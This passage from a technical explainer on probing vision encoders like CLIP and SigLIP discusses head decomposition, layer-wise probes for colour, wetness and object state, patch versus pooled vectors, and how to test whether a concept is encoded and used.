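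Removing the ten components most specific to location raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on a rebuilt version of Waterbirds from 50.7% to 74.4%. This supports the scores for location, but again not those for colour or texture.

*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) explains that each head in another version of CLIP has to handle several concepts because there are far fewer heads than concepts. *DeAR* (2026) nevertheless names one head each for colour, shape, texture, objects and location, all in layers 11 and 12. It measures specialisation by the entropy of a head's descriptive phrases across these five categories, which is zero if all the phrases fall in one category and 2.3 bits if they are spread evenly. The measure inherits any bias in how the phrases were chosen.

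A head can also make the embedding worse for a task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a smaller CLIP model, one at a time. Removing a single head raised average recall in image–text retrieval by up to 1.2%.

### When a model's answers hide the state

Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025) found in *STATUS Bench* that some models retain information about an object's state even when their answers are no better than chance. They tested models that take images and answer in words. The test used 404 pairs of similar video frames that differed in one object's state, such as a door that was slightly open in one frame and fully open in the other. The model chose between two descriptions for each frame separately. A pair counted as correct only if both choices were right, so chance was 25%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 18.3%.

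Most errors came from giving the same letter for both frames. Ukai and colleagues compared the probability of "A" for the two frames and assigned "A" to the frame where it was higher. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score to 73.3%. The comparison cancels a constant preference for one letter, much as subtracting a prompt's average similarity removes its overall advantage in text matching.

However, the new rule also raises chance to 50%, because it always gives the two frames different letters and so allows only two outcomes. With 404 pairs, the margin of error is about five points, so Llama 3.2 at 53.5% and VideoLLaMA3 at 52.2% may be no better than chance. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, at 77.5%, are well above it. Their image encoders must pass on some information about the state, because only the image differs between the two questions.

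This doesn't identify a layer. Ukai and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the two frames' image embeddings in Qwen2.5-VL. It averaged 0.433 for correct predictions and 0.447 for incorrect ones, a small difference given standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06. Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a probe could read the state, as the fried bacon example showed. Training a probe on each layer would be a more direct test. The models they studied did not include CLIP.

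### Useful features before the last layer

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya and colleagues (2025) trained encoders with the same kind of loss as CLIP and compared their layers on many tasks. The best features often came from layers before the last. In one experiment, they connected a language model to different layers of their largest encoder, which has 50 layers, and trained the combined model further.

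| Layer used | Average score | Text, charts and documents | Captioning | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 75.4 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 76.6 |
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 | 76.5 |

Almost all the drop in performance between layers 47 and 50 is on tasks that involve reading text, charts and documents. Captioning is slightly better from the last layer. This fits Bolya and colleagues' explanation that the final layers build a summary for matching captions and lose features useful for other tasks. Attributes that captions usually omit might be lost in the same way, but none of these tasks measures wetness, age or surface finish separately.

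In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled individual neurons across the layers of CLIP and three other Vision Transformers. For each neuron, an automatic method found the images that activated it most and chose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. Colour words were the main category in the first layer and almost absent from the last. Words for textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while words for objects, animals and plants became more common in later layers.

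CLIP's final embedding must contain colour information, because text matching usually named the colour of a plain shape on a neutral background. The labelling method gives each neuron only one label, so a neuron that responds to both bananas and yellow may count as an object neuron. A linear probe can also combine small colour signals from hundreds of neurons, none of which has a colour label. The labels themselves are uncertain, and in an earlier user study of the method, people thought only 55% to 80% of its descriptions fit.

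### Probing colour layer by layer

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained linear probes on every layer of CLIP and four other encoders to test whether an encoder links an object to its typical colour, such as yellow for a banana. They collected up to five images of each of 708 kinds of object and assigned each kind one of ten colours. They then converted the images to greyscale and evened out the brightness so that a probe could not detect the colour directly from the pixels.

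The probes used the average of the patch vectors and were tested only on kinds of objects absent from training. All five encoders did better than the 14% accuracy of always choosing the most common colour. For CLIP, accuracy improved through the layers and correlated closely with accuracy at recognising the object. Several other encoders, including SigLIP, did somewhat worse in their final layers than in the middle, so the best layer for reading colour depends on the encoder.

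Higher accuracy in a later layer means that a simple readout can extract the information more easily, not that the layer has added information about the photograph. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the previous layer, so a layer's vectors together cannot contain anything about the photograph that was missing from the previous layer's vectors or from the pixels.

### Patch vectors and the pooled embedding

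The final embedding can also be split into a sum over patches, because each head adds up contributions from the patch vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues made heat maps by taking the dot product of each patch's contribution with a text embedding. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the maps correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the next-best method. For the shape head, regions with triangles contributed most to the direction for "isosceles triangle".

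The contribution from a patch's position may include information from other parts of the photograph, because attention has mixed the patch vectors many times by the last layers. For example, the vector at a dog's position may include information about the wet road beneath it, so a probe on that vector could classify the dog as wet because of the road.

Individual patch vectors can retain details that pooling obscures. The simplest form of pooling averages the vectors, and a linear probe on the average gives the average of the patches' scores. Suppose wetness raises the score of one patch out of 196 by 4, while each patch's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging shrinks the difference to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.07, so a probe on the average would be right only 56% of the time. A probe on the affected patch alone would be right 98% of the time. This may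 be why DINOv2's scores for head roll rose so much when Shkolnikov's probes could learn which patches to weight.

In *ProbeScout*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on the same frozen SigLIP encoder. For each attribute, six probes used the pooled 768-number vector, and two used the 196 patch vectors and learned how to weight them. The researchers report average precision on 17 image searches that combined conditions, such as grey hair, eyeglasses and male.

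| Probe | Input | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | Pooled vector | 72.1 |
| Labels weighted by reliability | Pooled vector | 73.7 |
| Correction for unlabelled images | Pooled vector | 75.0 |
| Same correction, with a balance penalty | Pooled vector | 73.6 |
| Triplet loss | Pooled vector | 78.5 |
| Ranking loss | Pooled vector | 79.9 |
| Learned attention | Patch vectors | 79.5 |
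| Attention guided by the attribute's name | Patch vectors | 78.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the small neural network on the pooled vector and the learned-attention probe on the patch vectors, because both are trained on ordinary labels weighted to balance the classes. The patch vectors lead by seven points. But training with the ranking loss, which also uses unlabelled images, brings the pooled vector up to the same level. The pooled vector evidently contains most of what these searches need, and the gap depends heavily on how the probe is trained. Training a patch-vector probe with a ranking loss would show whether the patch vectors have a further advantage.

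Many of the searches are for car makes or actions, such as shearing a sheep, and each score covers a whole search rather than one attribute. The results therefore do not show whether patch vectors are better for reading wetness or surface finish, or whether CLIP would behave like SigLIP.

### From a successful probe to an encoded concept

Suppose a probe on CLIP's final embedding distinguishes wet things from dry ones with 85% accuracy. The conclusion that CLIP encodes wetness there depends on several premises:

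1. The probe does better than chance on photographs absent from its training.
2. It responds to wetness, not to something that usually accompanies wetness.
3. The encoder's training made wetness readable, so the success does not come from the probe's flexibility or from features that any network would have.
4. Wetness is easier to read here than in other layers or components.
5. CLIP's output, such as its similarity to a prompt, depends on this information.

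The first premise is enough to show that the embedding contains information correlated with the label, which is all someone needs to sort similar photographs. The second premise matters when the photographs change, and the others matter for claims about how CLIP works. The claim that CLIP uses a concept certainly requires the last premise. Whether the claim that a concept is "encoded" also requires it depends partly on how "encoded" is defined.

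**Correlated objects.** In MIT-States, a probe can partly predict "young" by recognising an animal. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that testing on new kinds of object does not fully remove this problem. A colour probe on the base version of DINOv2 reached 77.0% on colour photographs and still reached 43.8% on the greyscale ones. A probe trained on grey bananas may label a grey lemon "yellow" because the fruits share other features.

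Chen and colleagues also used images of objects in unusual colours. After the images were converted to greyscale, probes could still recover an object's typical colour but not its unusual one. This suited their aim of studying knowledge of typical colours, but it would be a flaw for someone who wants to read the visible colour. Showing a probe the same objects in full colour would reveal whether it reads the visible colour or the typical one. The equivalent test for wetness would use photographs of the same dog before and after a bath.

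A probe with hundreds of weights may memorise which groups of photographs carry which label. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for language models, measure how well a probe can do this. For MIT-States, one could flip a coin for each noun to label all its photographs "wet" or "dry". The probe could then predict labels for new photographs of those nouns only from the noun. If it scored 85% on the real labels and 80% on the random ones, memorising nouns could explain most of its success. A score near 50% on the random labels would rule out that explanation.

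Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one, as in the experiments on age and binding, helps show whether the encoder had to learn the attribute, which control tasks do not show.

**Information that is present but unused.** A probe can read a direction that has no effect on text matching. Removing the probe's direction w from an embedding gives

z′ = z − (w·z / |w|²) w

which changes the dot product with a prompt t by −(w·z)(w·t)/|w|². If w is at right angles to t, the prompt's score stays the same. CLIP's embeddings of two coloured solids come close to this situation, since linear probes could read which object had which colour and text matching barely could.

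If removing w did bring text matching between "wet dog" and "dry dog" down to chance, that would be strong evidence that text matching relies on w, but wetness could still be readable from the embedding. In the earlier example of a probe and an average that point in different directions, the dry dog was at (0, 0), the wet dog at (2, 0), the dry road at (4, 2) and the wet road at (6, 2), and the probe had w = (1, −2). Removing w moves the wet dog to (1.6, 0.8) and the wet road to (5.6, 2.8), while the dry points stay in place. All four points then lie on one line in the order dry, wet, dry, wet, so no linear readout can label them all correctly, but a probe trained only on dogs could still tell the wet dog from the dry one.

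Removing a whole head, by contrast, may change little even if CLIP uses colour, because other heads may carry it too. If removal does have a large effect, removing other heads might have a similar one, so the experiment needs a comparison with random heads. *Head Pursuit* (2025) includes this comparison for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Interfering with 16 or 32 selected heads significantly disrupted classification, and the researchers compared this with interfering with the same number of random heads in the same layers. These heads are in LLaVA's language model, so the result does not show where attributes can be read in the image encoder.

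Editing an embedding is a more direct test of whether CLIP uses a direction than removing that direction. The object swaps in CLEVR scenes were edits of this kind, applied to whole objects. For wetness, one could add the average difference between wet and dry embeddings to the embedding of a dry dog. If CLIP uses this direction for wetness, the prompt "wet dog" should then score higher than "dry dog", while the ranking of prompts for the dog's breed and colour should stay the same. Adding a random vector of the same length should not have this effect.
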